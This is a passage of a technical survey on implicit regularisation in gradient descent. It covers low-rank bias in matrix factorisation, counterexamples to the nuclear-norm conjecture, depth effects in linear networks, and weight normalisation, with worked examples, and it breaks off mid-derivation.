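Effective rank is a continuous measure of how many singular values are non-negligible. It equals e^H, where H = −Σ p_k log p_k is the entropy of the proportions p_k, and each p_k is a singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while singular values of 9 and 1 give 1.38.

In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) used this measure to test the conjecture. They generated random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10, revealed randomly chosen entries, and trained a product W_2W_1 of two full 100 × 100 matrices on the squared loss. They drew the initial weights from a Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation between 0.00025 and 0.001, and used step sizes over the same range. Training stopped when the loss fell below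 10⁻⁶ or after a million steps. For comparison, they used a convex solver to compute the fit with the smallest nuclear norm.

When many entries were known, both methods recovered the true matrix. Such experiments cannot distinguish the two hypotheses, because the fit with the smallest nuclear norm then also has the lowest rank. The same applies to recovery theorems that assume many well-spread measurements. With fewer known entries, factorisation reached a lower effective rank, a higher nuclear norm and a smaller error on the hidden entries than the other method.

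Smaller steps made no noticeable difference. Smaller starting weights strengthened the tendency towards low rank, which makes it hard to blame the departure from the minimum nuclear norm on a start too far from zero. Arora and colleagues also looked again at the 2017 simulations and found that there, too, the gap appeared where measurements were scarce. They suspected that no single norm or quasi-norm could describe the selection. (Adding a third layer strengthened the effect.)

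### A problem in which every norm diverges

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, confirmed this suspicion with a 2 × 2 completion problem. Entries (1,2) and (2,1) equal 1, entry (2,2) equals 0, and entry (1,1), written w, is unknown. Every matrix that fits these entries has determinant −1 and therefore rank 2. Its two singular values multiply to 1, and their sum, the nuclear norm, is √(w² + 4), which is smallest at w = 0. The effective rank is largest there, at 2, and falls to 1.06 at w = 10. It approaches its lower limit of 1 only as |w| goes to infinity, whereas a small norm keeps w bounded.

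Consider gradient flow on a product W_2W_1 from a balanced start, which for two layers means W_2ᵀW_2 = W_1W_1ᵀ. Each singular value of the product then changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so none reaches zero in finite time, and the determinant keeps its starting sign. If that sign is positive, then throughout training

w X_22 > X_12 X_21.

As the loss falls, the right-hand side tends to 1 and X_22 tends to 0, so |w| grows without bound. When the loss reaches 10⁻⁶, |w| exceeds 700. Every norm and quasi-norm of the matrix also goes to infinity, while the effective rank falls towards 1.

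If the entries of the starting product are independent and symmetric about zero, its determinant is positive with probability one half, however small the entries are. The argument assumes that training drives the loss to zero. Razin and Cohen proved that it does for two layers when the product starts at αI with α at most 1, and they observed it in their other experiments.

The endpoint goes to infinity in this example, so the 2017 conjecture, which concerns a finite limit, does not apply. Changing entry (2,2) to 0.01 gives finite fits and keeps the conflict. If the determinant starts positive, w must now be at least 100 at the end. The nuclear norm is then at least 100.01, but the fit with w = 0.01 has a nuclear norm of only 2.

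In this example, the symmetric model X = UUᵀ has no conflict between minimising rank and minimising the nuclear norm. Positive semidefinite matrices have non-negative determinants, which rules out every fit with w below 100, so the rank-1 fit at w = 100 also has the smallest trace and therefore the smallest nuclear norm. Refuting the original conjecture required a larger matrix and a better account of how training proceeds.

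### Greedy Low-Rank Learning

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, described training from a very small start as an explicit algorithm, Greedy Low-Rank Learning. It builds U one column at a time:

1. Begin with X = 0 and no columns.
2. Compute −∇f(X). If it has no positive eigenvalue, stop, because X already minimises f over all positive semidefinite matrices.
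3. Otherwise take the unit eigenvector u with the largest eigenvalue and append the column √ε u to U, where ε is tiny.
4. Train all the columns of U by gradient descent until the gradient vanishes, and return to step 2.

Gradient flow on a full matrix U behaves in a similar way because of what happens near zero. There −∇f(X) is close to the constant matrix Q = −∇f(0), so dU/dt = QU and U(t) = e^(Qt) U(0). If Q has eigenvalues μ_1 > μ_2 ≥ …, the part of U along the first eigenvector grows like e^(μ_1 t) and the next part like e^(μ_2 t). When the first has grown from √α to 1, the second has reached only about

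(√α)^(1 − μ_2/μ_1),

which tends to zero with α. The matrix X therefore leaves the neighbourhood of zero almost exactly at rank 1. Training then approaches a point where the gradient vanishes. If that point does not fit the data, it is a saddle, and the same process amplifies one new direction there.

If the entire matrix is known, the growth of each eigenvalue has a closed form. Let the target have eigenvalues μ_1, …, μ_n and let X start at αI. Each eigenvalue σ_i of X obeys dσ_i/dt = 2σ_i(μ_i − σ_i), with solution

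σ_i(t) = α μ_i / (α + (μ_i − α) e^(−2μ_i t)).

It stays near zero until about t = log(1/α)/(2μ_i) and then rises quickly to μ_i. For a target with eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1 and α = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives these values.

| Time | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Third eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 3.99 | 0.048 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 1.99 | 0.022 |
| 9 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.985 |

Here X passes close to a rank-1 and then a rank-2 matrix on its way to the only fit, which has rank 3. *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) treats such low-rank stages as time windows. It proves that a window exists for gradient descent with finite steps if α is small enough and the step size is below a threshold that depends on α and the gap between neighbouring eigenvalues.

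For partly known matrices, Li and colleagues proved different results for the first stage and the later ones. The first-stage theorem requires the largest eigenvalue of Q to be positive and unique. It also requires the share of the starting matrices along that eigenvalue's eigenvector to stay above a fixed positive value as the matrices shrink. Under these conditions, gradient flow's path converges to the greedy algorithm's rank-1 path. If the rank-1 path stays bounded and ends at a minimiser of f, and f is analytic (as any squared loss is), then gradient flow also ends there as α tends to zero.

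In later stages, training must come close to a matrix that is a local minimum among matrices of its rank, and must approach it with a definite component along the next eigenvector. That eigenvector's eigenvalue must again be larger than all the others. Li and colleagues expected these conditions to hold for typical problems but did not prove this.

Convergence to the greedy path can be slow in α. For the first stage, the proved bound on the distance between the two paths is proportional to the size of the starting matrix raised to the power

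(μ_1 − μ_2)/(3μ_1 − μ_2).

In one experiment, the true matrix was 20 × 20 with rank 3, and each entry had a 30% chance of being known. The two leading eigenvalues of Q were 6.23 and 5.41, so the power is about 0.06, and cutting the bound tenfold would require a starting matrix about 10¹⁶ times smaller. In practice, gradient descent came visibly closer to the greedy path as the starting matrix shrank. When each entry had a 25% chance of being known, the greedy algorithm recovered the true matrix completely, but minimising the nuclear norm did not.

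### The 4 × 4 counterexample

Given the theorem for the first stage, one way to refute the nuclear-norm conjecture is to find a problem where the rank-1 path ends at a fit, but another fit has a smaller nuclear norm. Li and colleagues constructed such a problem for every R above 1. The known entries and two of the fits for R = 100 are below.

| Row | Known entries | Fit of rank 2 | Fit of rank 1 |
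|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ?, ?, 1, 100 | 100, 1, 1, 100 | 1, 100, 1, 100 |
| 2 | ?, ?, 100, ? | 1, 100, 100, 1 | 100, 10⁴, 100, 10⁴ |
| 3 | 1, 100, ?, ? | 1, 100, 100, 1 | 1, 100, 1, 100 |
| 4 | 100, ?, ?, ? | 100, 1, 1, 100 | 100, 10⁴, 100, 10⁴ |
| Nuclear norm | | 400 | 20,002 |

Every positive semidefinite matrix that fits the data has a nuclear norm of at least 400. The nuclear norm of such a matrix is its trace, X_11 + X_22 + X_33 + X_44. Because the matrix is positive semidefinite, X_11 + X_44 ≥ 2X_14 = 200 and X_22 + X_33 ≥ 2X_23 = 200.

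To find where training goes, start with Q, which has the known values in their places and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are approximately 100.5, 99.5, −99.5 and −100.5. The eigenvector for the largest has the form (x, y, x, y), with y slightly smaller than x. A single column of this form keeps it throughout training, because the known entries treat rows 1 and 3 alike and rows 2 and 4 alike along it. The loss then depends on two numbers only:

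½ (x² − 1)² + (xy − 100)².

The loss has zero gradient at three points, (0, 0), (1, 100) and (−1, −100). Gradient flow lowers the loss from its value at (0, 0), so it cannot return there, and Li and colleagues showed that x and y stay bounded, so training ends at (1, 100) or (−1, −100). Both give the rank-1 matrix in the table, with a trace of 1 + 10,000 + 1 + 10,000 = 20,002. That matrix fits every known entry, so the theorem applies to the full 4 × 4 matrix U. As α shrinks to zero, the endpoint of gradient flow on the squared loss from αX_0 approaches the rank-1 fit for every full-rank X_0, which contradicts the 2017 conjecture.

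The top right quarter of this matrix is the 2 × 2 problem with entry (2,2) equal to 0.01, multiplied by 100 and with its rows and columns in reverse order. Because this block is off the diagonal of the larger matrix, the sign restriction that had hidden the conflict no longer applies to it.

The result concerns the limit α → 0. With R = 100, the two positive eigenvalues of Q are so close that, by the estimate from the linear phase, α must be about 10⁻²⁰⁰ before the second direction shrinks to a tenth of the first. A smaller R gives a less dramatic but more practical example. With R = 2, the nuclear norms are 10 and 8, the eigenvalues are 2.56 and 1.56, and by the same estimate α must be about 10⁻⁵.

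In his 2026 monograph, Zhao calls the general conjecture false and warns against simply replacing the l1 norm with the nuclear norm when moving from vectors to matrices.

### The pattern of known entries

Low rank does not describe every case either. In *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024) found that the solution depends heavily on which entries are known. They call a pattern of known entries connected if any known entry can be reached from any other by steps between known entries in the same row or column. They trained a product AB of two full matrices from small Gaussian weights on many 4 × 4 problems with true matrices of rank 1 to 3 and randomly placed known entries.

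With connected patterns, training consistently reached the lowest rank that fits the known entries. With disconnected patterns, it generally reached neither the lowest rank nor the smallest nuclear norm, except that it reached the smallest nuclear norm when the known entries formed separate, completely known blocks. Bai and colleagues proved this exception for gradient flow from a vanishing full-rank start, assuming that the endpoints converge to a matrix that fits the known entries. The measurements need not commute, so the theorem covers cases that the 2017 proof does not.

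A series of three 3 × 3 problems shows all of these outcomes:

| Row | First problem | Second problem | Third problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, ? | 1, 2, ? | 1, 2, ? |
| 2 | 3, ?, ? | 3, 4, ? | 3, 4, ? |
| 3 | ?, ?, 5 | ?, ?, 5 | 6, ?, 5 |
| Smallest nuclear norm? | no | yes | no |
| Lowest rank? | no | no | yes |

Adding the 4 completes the upper block, and adding the 6 joins that block to the entry 5.

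Another of their examples shows why disconnected patterns prevent rank minimisation. The corners of a 3 × 3 matrix are 1, 3, 3 and 9, the centre is 5, and the other four entries are unknown. The vector v = (1, √5, 3) gives a rank-1 fit vvᵀ, but training ended at rank 2. The reason is easiest to see in the symmetric model, where entry (i, j) of UUᵀ is the inner product of rows i and j of U. Row 2 affects only one known entry, the centre, which equals its squared length, so gradient flow changes the length of row 2 but not its direction. Rows 1 and 3 align with each other to fit the corners, while row 2 keeps its random initial direction, however small α is. The rank is therefore 2 unless that direction happens to match theirs. In every case the nuclear norm equals the trace, 1 + 5 + 9 = 15, which is the smallest possible value.

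The greedy algorithm also fails to find the rank-1 fit in this example. Its first eigenvector comes from the corners alone and has a zero in the second position. The first stage therefore fits the corners and leaves the centre at zero, and the second stage adds a separate column for the centre. The result has rank 2, with zeros in all the unknown entries, where gradient flow usually gives other values. Li and colleagues' equivalence between the two methods fails here because the first stage ends at a saddle among rank-1 matrices rather than a local minimum.

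Connectivity has a slightly different meaning in the symmetric model, where row i and column i share the same weights. The known entries of the 4 × 4 counterexample are connected only because of this sharing, and would form two unconnected groups if the rows and columns had separate weights.

Greedy learning thus does not always find the lowest rank, and the evidence that it does so for connected patterns is experimental. Bai and colleagues proved that training ends at the lowest rank if it reaches the best possible fit at every rank along the way, but they left open whether connectivity guarantees this. In their 2026 survey, Chou and colleagues likewise treat the low-rank bias of matrix factorisation as an expectation based on the vector case.

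The condition of reaching the best fit at every rank can be hard to meet, because the loss may have poor local minima among matrices of a fixed rank. *Factorization Approach for Low-complexity Matrix Completion Problems* (2021) constructs n × n problems with a rank-1 solution that gradient flow, restricted to rank 1 and started at random, finds with a probability of order 2^(−n/2) at most. For n = 40 that is about one in a million. The greedy algorithm starts each stage from a specific direction rather than a random one, so this probability does not directly apply to it. But if its first stage stopped at one of the wrong minima, the algorithm would have to add a second column, even though one was enough.

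Razin and Cohen point out that finding the lowest-rank fit is computationally hard in the worst case, which is another reason to doubt a general guarantee that gradient descent finds it. They suggest that gradient descent searches for low rank only locally.

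## What does depth change in a linear network?

A linear network of depth N multiplies its input by N weight matrices in turn, so it computes Wx with

W = W_N W_{N−1} … W_1.

The factorisations in the previous section had depth 2. If the hidden layers are wide enough, further layers add no new functions, since a product of matrices is still a matrix, and only change how gradient descent moves W. More depth strengthens the tendency towards low rank when W has many rows and columns. In a network with a single output, W is one row, and the effect of depth depends on which weights the layers contain. α is again the size of the starting weights, so W in an N-layer network starts at a size of about α^N.

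### A conserved difference between layers

Let G be the matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of W. By the chain rule, gradient flow on layer j obeys

dW_j/dt = −(W_N … W_{j+1})ᵀ G (W_{j−1} … W_1)ᵀ.

Multiply this equation on the right by W_jᵀ, and the equation for layer j+1 on the left by W_{j+1}ᵀ. The right-hand sides become identical, so

W_{j+1}ᵀ (dW_{j+1}/dt) = (dW_j/dt) W_jᵀ.

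Adding the transpose to each side gives the derivative of W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} on the left and that of W_jW_jᵀ on the right. The difference

W_{j+1}ᵀ W_{j+1} − W_j W_jᵀ

therefore keeps its starting value throughout training, whatever the data and whatever differentiable loss we use. Balancedness is the property that this difference is zero for every pair of adjacent layers. Starting every layer at αI gives exact balance. Small random weights give approximate balance, because the difference is then of order α². Gradient descent with small steps preserves the difference approximately.

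### Large singular values grow faster

If two adjacent layers are balanced, they have the same nonzero singular values, and the output directions of the first layer match the input directions of the second. A singular value s that all the layers share then becomes σ = s^N in the product. Let u and v be its output and input directions in W, and let g = uᵀGv. Each layer obeys ds/dt = −s^(N−1) g, and so

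dσ/dt = N s^(N−1) (ds/dt) = −N σ^(2−2/N) g.

Arora and colleagues proved this equation in 2019 for gradient flow from a balanced start and any analytic loss. It holds even while the directions u and v rotate. For a given g, a singular value changes at a rate proportional to its size raised to the power 2 − 2/N. The power is 0 at depth 1, 1 at depth 2 and 4/3 at depth 3, and approaches 2 as depth increases.

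To see the effect, suppose that we know the whole target matrix, that its singular values are 3 and 1, and that the loss is half the sum of squared errors. Let both singular values of W start at 10⁻⁶, in the right directions. While σ is far below its target μ, −g is close to μ. At depth 2 this gives

σ = 10⁻⁶ e^(2μt).

When the first singular value has grown a millionfold, to 1, the second has grown by only the cube root of a million, to 10⁻⁴. At depth 3 the solution is

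σ^(−1/3) = 100 − μt.

For μ = 3, the right-hand side reaches zero at t = 33.3, which is roughly when the first singular value rises rapidly to its target. At that time, the second singular value is (66.7)⁻³, or 3.4 × 10⁻⁶.

| Depth | Time at which the first value becomes large | Second value at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 33 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 | 167 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

A smaller initialisation widens the gap at depth 2, but at depth 3 or more the second value grows by a factor of (3/2)^(N/(N−2)) in this approximation, however small the initialisation is. The factor is 3.4 at depth 3 and 2.3 at depth 4, and it stays above 1.5 at any depth.

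With a fully known target the gap is temporary, because the second singular value eventually reaches 1 at every depth. The gap can be permanent when the data are incomplete, as Arora and colleagues illustrate with a single measurement. If the measurement is 3W_11 + W_22 = 3 and every layer starts at the same multiple of the identity, the formulas above still apply apart from a change in the speed of time, but training stops as soon as the measurement fits. Singular values that start at 10⁻⁶ end at (0.9, 0.3) at depth 1, about (1, 10⁻⁴) at depth 2, and about (1, 3.3 × 10⁻⁶) at depth 3.

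### Completing a matrix at depths 2, 3 and 4

Arora and colleagues extended the two-layer completion experiments described in the previous section to products of three and four full matrices. To compare depths, they set both the step size and the standard deviation of the starting weights to 0.001. When few entries were known, depths 3 and 4 recovered the hidden entries much more accurately than depth 2. When more entries were known, all three depths recovered the hidden ones well.

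Adding a fourth layer made no visible difference. Smaller starting weights, which had lowered the effective rank at depth 2, had no observable effect at depths 3 and 4. Both findings agree with the small-value calculation, in which the third layer brings most of the gain and the size of the starting weights matters much more at depth 2 than at greater depths. Arora and colleagues thought that two layers might match three, but only with starting weights far smaller than is usual in deep learning.

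Arora and colleagues proved that when the measurement matrices commute and all layers start at αI, the limit as α → 0 has the smallest nuclear norm at every depth, assuming that the limit exists and fits the data. This rules out the natural guess that depth N minimises the quasi-norm of the singular values with p = 2/N, which comes closer to counting the nonzero singular values as N grows. In their counterexample, a 3 × 3 matrix must satisfy W_11 = W_22 and W_33 = W_11 − 1. Training selects the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1 and 0. Changing entries (1,2) and (2,1) from 0 to 0.5 gives another fit, with singular values 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The nuclear norm is still 2, but the quasi-norm for depth 4 (p = ½) falls from 4 to 3.73.

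### With one output there is only one singular value

If the network has one output, W is a row vector wᵀ, and its only nonzero singular value is its length ‖w‖. Depth therefore cannot slow the growth of a second singular value through the equation for dσ/dt. If such a network is fully connected, with every weight of every layer free, depth does not affect which solution training selects in the limits that theorems cover.

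For the squared loss, Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020) proved in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* that gradient flow selects the shortest fit at every depth as the initial scale α tends to zero, provided that it drives the loss to zero. Each row of the first layer's gradient is a multiple of the same combination of the inputs, so the part of W_1 orthogonal to all the inputs never changes. This part stays at size α and the other layers remain bounded, so w ends within order α of the span of the inputs. The shortest fit is the only fit in that span.

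With the logistic loss, the weights grow without bound. The last layer W_N is a row, so W_NᵀW_N has rank one. The difference between W_NᵀW_N and W_{N−1}W_{N−1}ᵀ is conserved, so it becomes negligible relative to both as they grow. Layer N−1, scaled to norm 1, therefore approaches a rank-one matrix, and the same argument applies to each earlier layer in turn.

Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, proved this for gradient flow on linearly separable data, assuming that the starting point has a nonzero gradient and a loss no higher than the zero predictor's. The loss then tends to zero, every layer approaches rank one, and each layer's output direction aligns with the next layer's input direction. For the logistic and exponential losses, w also converges to the l2 maximum-margin direction for almost all datasets whose support vectors span the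 input space. Similar results hold for gradient descent with the logistic loss if the step size shrinks suitably.

Ji and Telgarsky (2020) later strengthened the margin result in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*. They showed that under gradient flow, w converges to the l2 maximum-margin direction at any depth once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every example correctly. Their result requires no condition on the support vectors.

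### Diagonal and convolutional classifiers

Other linear networks favour different classifiers at different depths. In a diagonal network of depth N, each coefficient b_j is the product of N separate weights. In a linear convolutional network, each layer except the last slides a filter around its input, applying the same weights at every position and treating the input's two ends as joined. The last layer is an ordinary row of weights.

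A general result for homogeneous networks explains why they differ. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by c > 0 multiplies its output by a fixed power of c, here c^N. With a logistic or exponential loss, the weights, taken together, converge in direction to a KKT point of the problem of minimising the sum of squared weights subject to the label times the output being at least 1 on every example. So we can ask how small the sum of squared weights can be for a given coefficient vector b.

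The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives the answer. If N numbers have product b_j, the sum of their squares is at least N|b_j|^(2/N), with equality when they all have the same absolute value. For a diagonal network the minimum is therefore

N (|b_1|^(2/N) + … + |b_d|^(2/N)),

which ranks vectors in the same order as the l_(2/N) quasi-norm. In a fully connected network, the same inequality applied to the lengths of the layers gives N‖b‖^(2/N). Its order is that of the ordinary l2 norm at every depth.

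The Fourier transform reduces the convolutional case to the diagonal one, because it preserves a vector's length and turns convolution into multiplication at each frequency. The network therefore favours a small l_(2/N) quasi-norm of the Fourier coefficients, and so a predictor made of few frequencies. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* for gradient descent on the exponential loss, with filters as long as the input.

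Yun and colleagues compare the three architectures at depth 2 on a dataset of two points, (1, 2) with label +1 and (0, −3) with label −1. For inputs with two entries, the Fourier coefficients of b are (b1 + b2)/√2 and (b1 − b2)/√2. The last column below gives the small-α limit for the toy equation under squared loss.

| Network | Measure of size | Smallest separator with margins of at least 1 | Fit of b1 + 2 b2 = 2 |
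|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | l2 norm | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.8) |
| Diagonal | l1 norm | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| Convolutional | l1 norm of the Fourier coefficients | (0.33, 0.33) | (0.67, 0.67) |

The convolutional network chooses equal coefficients because they contain only the constant frequency.

### Where theorems guarantee only a KKT point

At depth 2, the margin problem for b uses the l1 norm, which is convex, so any KKT point is a global optimum. At depth N ≥ 3, it uses the l_(2/N) quasi-norm, which is not convex, and training can end at a point that is not optimal.

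A single example with input (1, 2) and label +1 shows this at depth 3. Two separators on the axes, (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), meet the condition b1 + 2 b2 ≥ 1 with equality. The sum |b1|^(2/3) + |b2|^(2/3) is 1 at (1, 0) and only 0.63 at (0, 0.5), but (1, 0) is still a local minimum. Raising b2 from 0 to a small δ adds δ^(2/3) to the sum, which is more than the reduction from lowering b1 by 2δ. If the weights of b1 start at 3α and those of b2 at α, gradient flow on the exponential loss sends b1 to infinity while b2 stays at or below 27α³. The direction of (b1, b2) therefore tends to (1, 0) for every α.

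The theorems also make assumptions about training. Gunasekar and colleagues assumed that the loss tends to zero and that both the weights and the gradient with respect to b converge in direction. Yun and colleagues replaced the first assumption with a condition on the starting weights, which holds with probability 1 if the last layer is set to zero and the others are drawn at random. They also removed the assumption that the weights converge in direction. The conference version of their paper wrongly stated that the assumption about the gradient was unnecessary too. A corrected version restores it and leaves open whether it can be removed.

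### Linear tensor networks

Yun and colleagues put all these architectures into one framework. At depth 2 they write the output as

f(x) = v_1ᵀ M(x) v_2,

where v_1 and v_2 are vectors that hold the weights of the two layers, and the entries of the matrix M(x) depend linearly on the input. Deeper networks have one weight vector per layer, and M(x) becomes a tensor, an array with N indices. This is a linear tensor network. For inputs with two entries, the diagonal network has a matrix M(x) with rows (x_1, 0) and (0, x_2). The convolutional network has rows (x_1, x_2) and (x_2, x_1).

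Both matrices have singular directions that do not depend on x. For the diagonal network, they are the coordinate axes, with values x_1 and x_2. For the convolutional network, they are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with values x_1 + x_2 and x_1 − x_2. Yun and colleagues call a network orthogonally decomposable if M(x) is a sum of fixed orthogonal directions, each multiplied by an entry of Sx, where S is a fixed matrix. Rotating each layer's weights into those directions turns the network into a diagonal one with input Sx. If S is invertible, training with the exponential loss leads to a stationary point of the l_(2/N) margin problem for the transformed coefficients (S⁻¹)ᵀb.

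For example, with the input (1, 2), the values for the diagonal network are 1 and 2, so at depth 2 it selects the second coefficient. The values for the convolutional network are 3 and −1, so it selects the constant frequency.

The same change of variables extends the squared-loss results for diagonal networks. If the first N − 1 layers start with equal weights in the rotated coordinates and the last layer starts at zero, gradient flow minimises a penalty that changes from a weighted l1 norm to a weighted l2 norm as α grows. The theorem requires S and the directions to be real, and it proves convergence to a fit rather than assuming it.

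Fully connected networks do not have fixed singular directions, and a separate argument covers them. Convolutional networks with short filters also fall outside the decomposable class, but Yun and colleagues found the direction that a depth-2 network selects when trained on a single example. A filter of length 1 gives the l2 maximum-margin direction. With a filter of length 2 and label +1, no standard norm describes the selected direction, which is twice the input plus its two circular shifts if neighbouring entries are positively correlated, and twice the input minus the shifts if they are negatively correlated. For example, the input (2, 1, 0) gives the smoother direction (5, 4, 3).

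### Initialisation still matters at finite accuracy

In the limit of infinite training, the size of the starting weights does not change which margin problem applies to a diagonal classifier. Real training stops at some positive loss ε, and then the size matters a great deal. A single example shows how. Take the input (1, 2) with label +1, the exponential loss, and the depth-2 model b_j = u_j² − v_j² with all weights starting at α. The coefficients again have the form b_j = 2α² sinh(ν_j), with ν a multiple of (1, 2), and the loss is ε when

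b1 + 2 b2 = log(1/ε).

So training to loss ε gives the same coefficients as fitting a target of log(1/ε) with the squared loss. The ratio b1/b2 is 0.5 in the l2 maximum-margin direction and 0 in the l1 direction.

| α | b1/b2 at loss 10⁻¹⁰ | b1/b2 at loss 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.488 |
| 1 | 0.285 | 0.095 |
| 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.009 |

In *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020) extended this calculation to general separable data and any depth N ≥ 2, for gradient flow on the exponential loss. They let α grow as ε shrinks. If log(1/ε) grows more slowly than α^N, training selects the l2 maximum-margin direction, as in the lazy regime. If α^N / log(1/ε) tends to a positive number μ, training selects the classifier that minimises the squared-loss potential, with μ in place of α^N, subject to the margin constraints. If log(1/ε) grows faster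 than α^N, training selects the l1 maximum-margin direction.

The last two results require that examples off the margin in the limit already stay away from it during the later part of training. This condition can fail, particularly at depth N ≥ 3, where the final direction should be a stationary point for the l_(2/N) quasi-norm but is not always the l1 optimum. In simulations at depth 3 with large α, the classifier first reached the l2 direction, then roughly followed the predicted path, and finally turned towards the l_(2/3) solution.

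On a dataset of three points, a depth-2 network with α = 100 had to reach a loss of about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰ just to leave the l2 direction. Even with α = 1, it had to reach about 10⁻⁴³⁴ to come close to the l1 direction. For the same α^N, deeper networks approached the l1 direction at higher losses. Smaller starting weights also helped, but they make training spend longer near the saddle at zero.

Yun and colleagues had the same problem in their two-point experiment. After two million steps the loss was around 10⁻⁵ or lower, but the coefficients still depended strongly on the initialisation. At such losses, the limiting margin problem poorly predicts the trained classifier.

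### Convergence at four layers

It is hard to prove that training a deep factorisation fits the target, because the loss has saddles where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. *Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization under Random Initialization* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proves it for gradient descent on a product of four square matrices initialised with small random Gaussian weights. The number of steps grows polynomially with the size of the matrices. The theorem requires a fully known target with equal singular values, a sufficiently small step size, and a penalty on the squared differences W_jW_jᵀ − W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1}, which pushes the layers towards balance.

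Training succeeds with high probability when the weights are complex, but the proved probability is only about one half when they are real. Under balanced gradient flow, a real determinant keeps its sign, as in the 2 × 2 completion problem, so the half of random starts with the wrong sign approach a saddle instead of the target. A complex determinant avoids this obstacle because it can change its phase without passing through zero.

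Equal singular values also grow at equal rates, so this theorem settles whether training fits the target but offers no evidence about low-rank bias.

### Low-rank stages with a noisy target

For unequal eigenvalues, the available theorems use a more special start. Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization*, analysed gradient descent at every depth N ≥ 2 for a known symmetric target, with all layers starting at αI. They proved convergence when the step size is below

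1 / ((3N − 2) M^(2N−2)),

where M is the larger of α and the N-th root of the target's largest singular value. For a largest singular value of 3 and small α, the bound is 0.083 at depth 2 and 0.033 at depth 3. As at depth 2, larger eigenvalues appear first.

When all layers start at the same multiple of the identity, training recovers the target's positive eigenvalues but replaces each negative one with zero. For example, a diagonal target with entries 3 and −1 leads to 3 and 0. This happens because all the layers share the same eigenvalue in each direction, and it cannot cross zero. If one layer starts at a slightly smaller multiple of the identity, gradient descent recovers the whole target.

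Measured matrices usually contain noise, which adds small eigenvalues. Suppose noise adds an eigenvalue of 0.01 to a target with eigenvalues 3 and 1, and all three eigenvalues of W start at 10⁻⁶. At depth 2, the eigenvalue with target 1 reaches half its target value at t = 6.9, and the noise eigenvalue does so at t = 460. At depth 3, these times are about 99 and 9,600. At both depths, W is close to the noiseless rank-2 matrix for most of the time between these two points.

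*Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* proves that such a window still exists when a positive semidefinite target is perturbed, provided the perturbation is small enough and the gaps between eigenvalues are large enough. During the window, the effective rank of W (its nuclear norm divided by its largest singular value) stays close to that of the best low-rank approximation of the noiseless target, with an error bound that depends on the size of the perturbation. The perturbation also shifts the start and end of the window. If gradient descent continues past the window, it fits the noise too.

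## What does weight normalisation change?

Extra layers can change which solution training selects without changing the set of available predictors, and so can weight normalisation. Tim Salimans and Diederik Kingma introduced this technique in 2016 as a substitute for batch normalisation, the subject of the next section. It writes a weight vector as

w = g v / ‖v‖

and trains the length g and the vector v separately. In a network, each neuron can have its own g and v. Under squared loss, weight normalisation can make training end where ordinary training from much smaller weights would end, but from some starting points it has the opposite effect.

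### The gradient flow of length and direction

Let u = v/‖v‖ be the direction of w, and let ∇L be the gradient of the loss with respect to w. The chain rule gives

∂L/∂g = u·∇L and ∂L/∂v = (g/‖v‖) (∇L − (u·∇L) u).

The last bracket is the part of ∇L at right angles to w. The length g therefore responds only to the part of the gradient along w, and v responds only to the rest. The two can have different step sizes, so let c be the step size for g divided by the step size for v. Gradient flow is then

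dg/dt = −c (u·∇L) and dv/dt = −(g/‖v‖) (∇L − (u·∇L) u).

Since w = gu, it follows that

dw/dt = −c (u·∇L) u − (g²/‖v‖²) (∇L − (u·∇L) u).

Plain gradient flow on w has a factor of 1 in both terms. If c and ‖v‖ are both 1, weight normalisation turns w more slowly than plain flow when ‖w‖ < 1 and faster when ‖w‖ > 1.

### Scale invariance and the effective step size

Multiplying v by a positive number changes neither w nor the model's output, a property called scale invariance. The loss is therefore constant along the ray through v, so its gradient in v is perpendicular to v. By the formula above, doubling v halves this gradient.

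Under gradient flow, ‖v‖² changes at the rate 2 v·(dv/dt) = 0, so ‖v‖ keeps its starting value. A finite step of size η moves v along a tangent to the sphere and therefore ends outside it. By Pythagoras,

‖v(t+1)‖² = ‖v(t)‖² + η² ‖∂L/∂v‖²,

so finite steps can only lengthen v. To first order, each step changes u by −η/‖v‖² times g (∇L − (u·∇L) u), an expression that doesn't depend on ‖v‖. The effective step size for the direction is therefore η/‖v‖².

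This means that an overly large step reduces the effective size of later steps. Suppose that ‖v‖ = 1, the gradient in v has length 1, and η = 100. One step increases ‖v‖ to about 100 and reduces the effective step size from 100 to about 0.01.

### Normalised least squares

Let w be the coefficients of a linear model with squared loss, and let w⊥ be the component of w orthogonal to every input. The gradient has no component in these orthogonal directions, so plain gradient flow leaves w⊥ at its starting value.

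With normalisation, w⊥ does change. Take ‖v‖ = 1, so that v = u. Projecting the equation for v gives

du⊥/dt = g (u·∇L) u⊥ = −(1/(2c)) (dg²/dt) u⊥.

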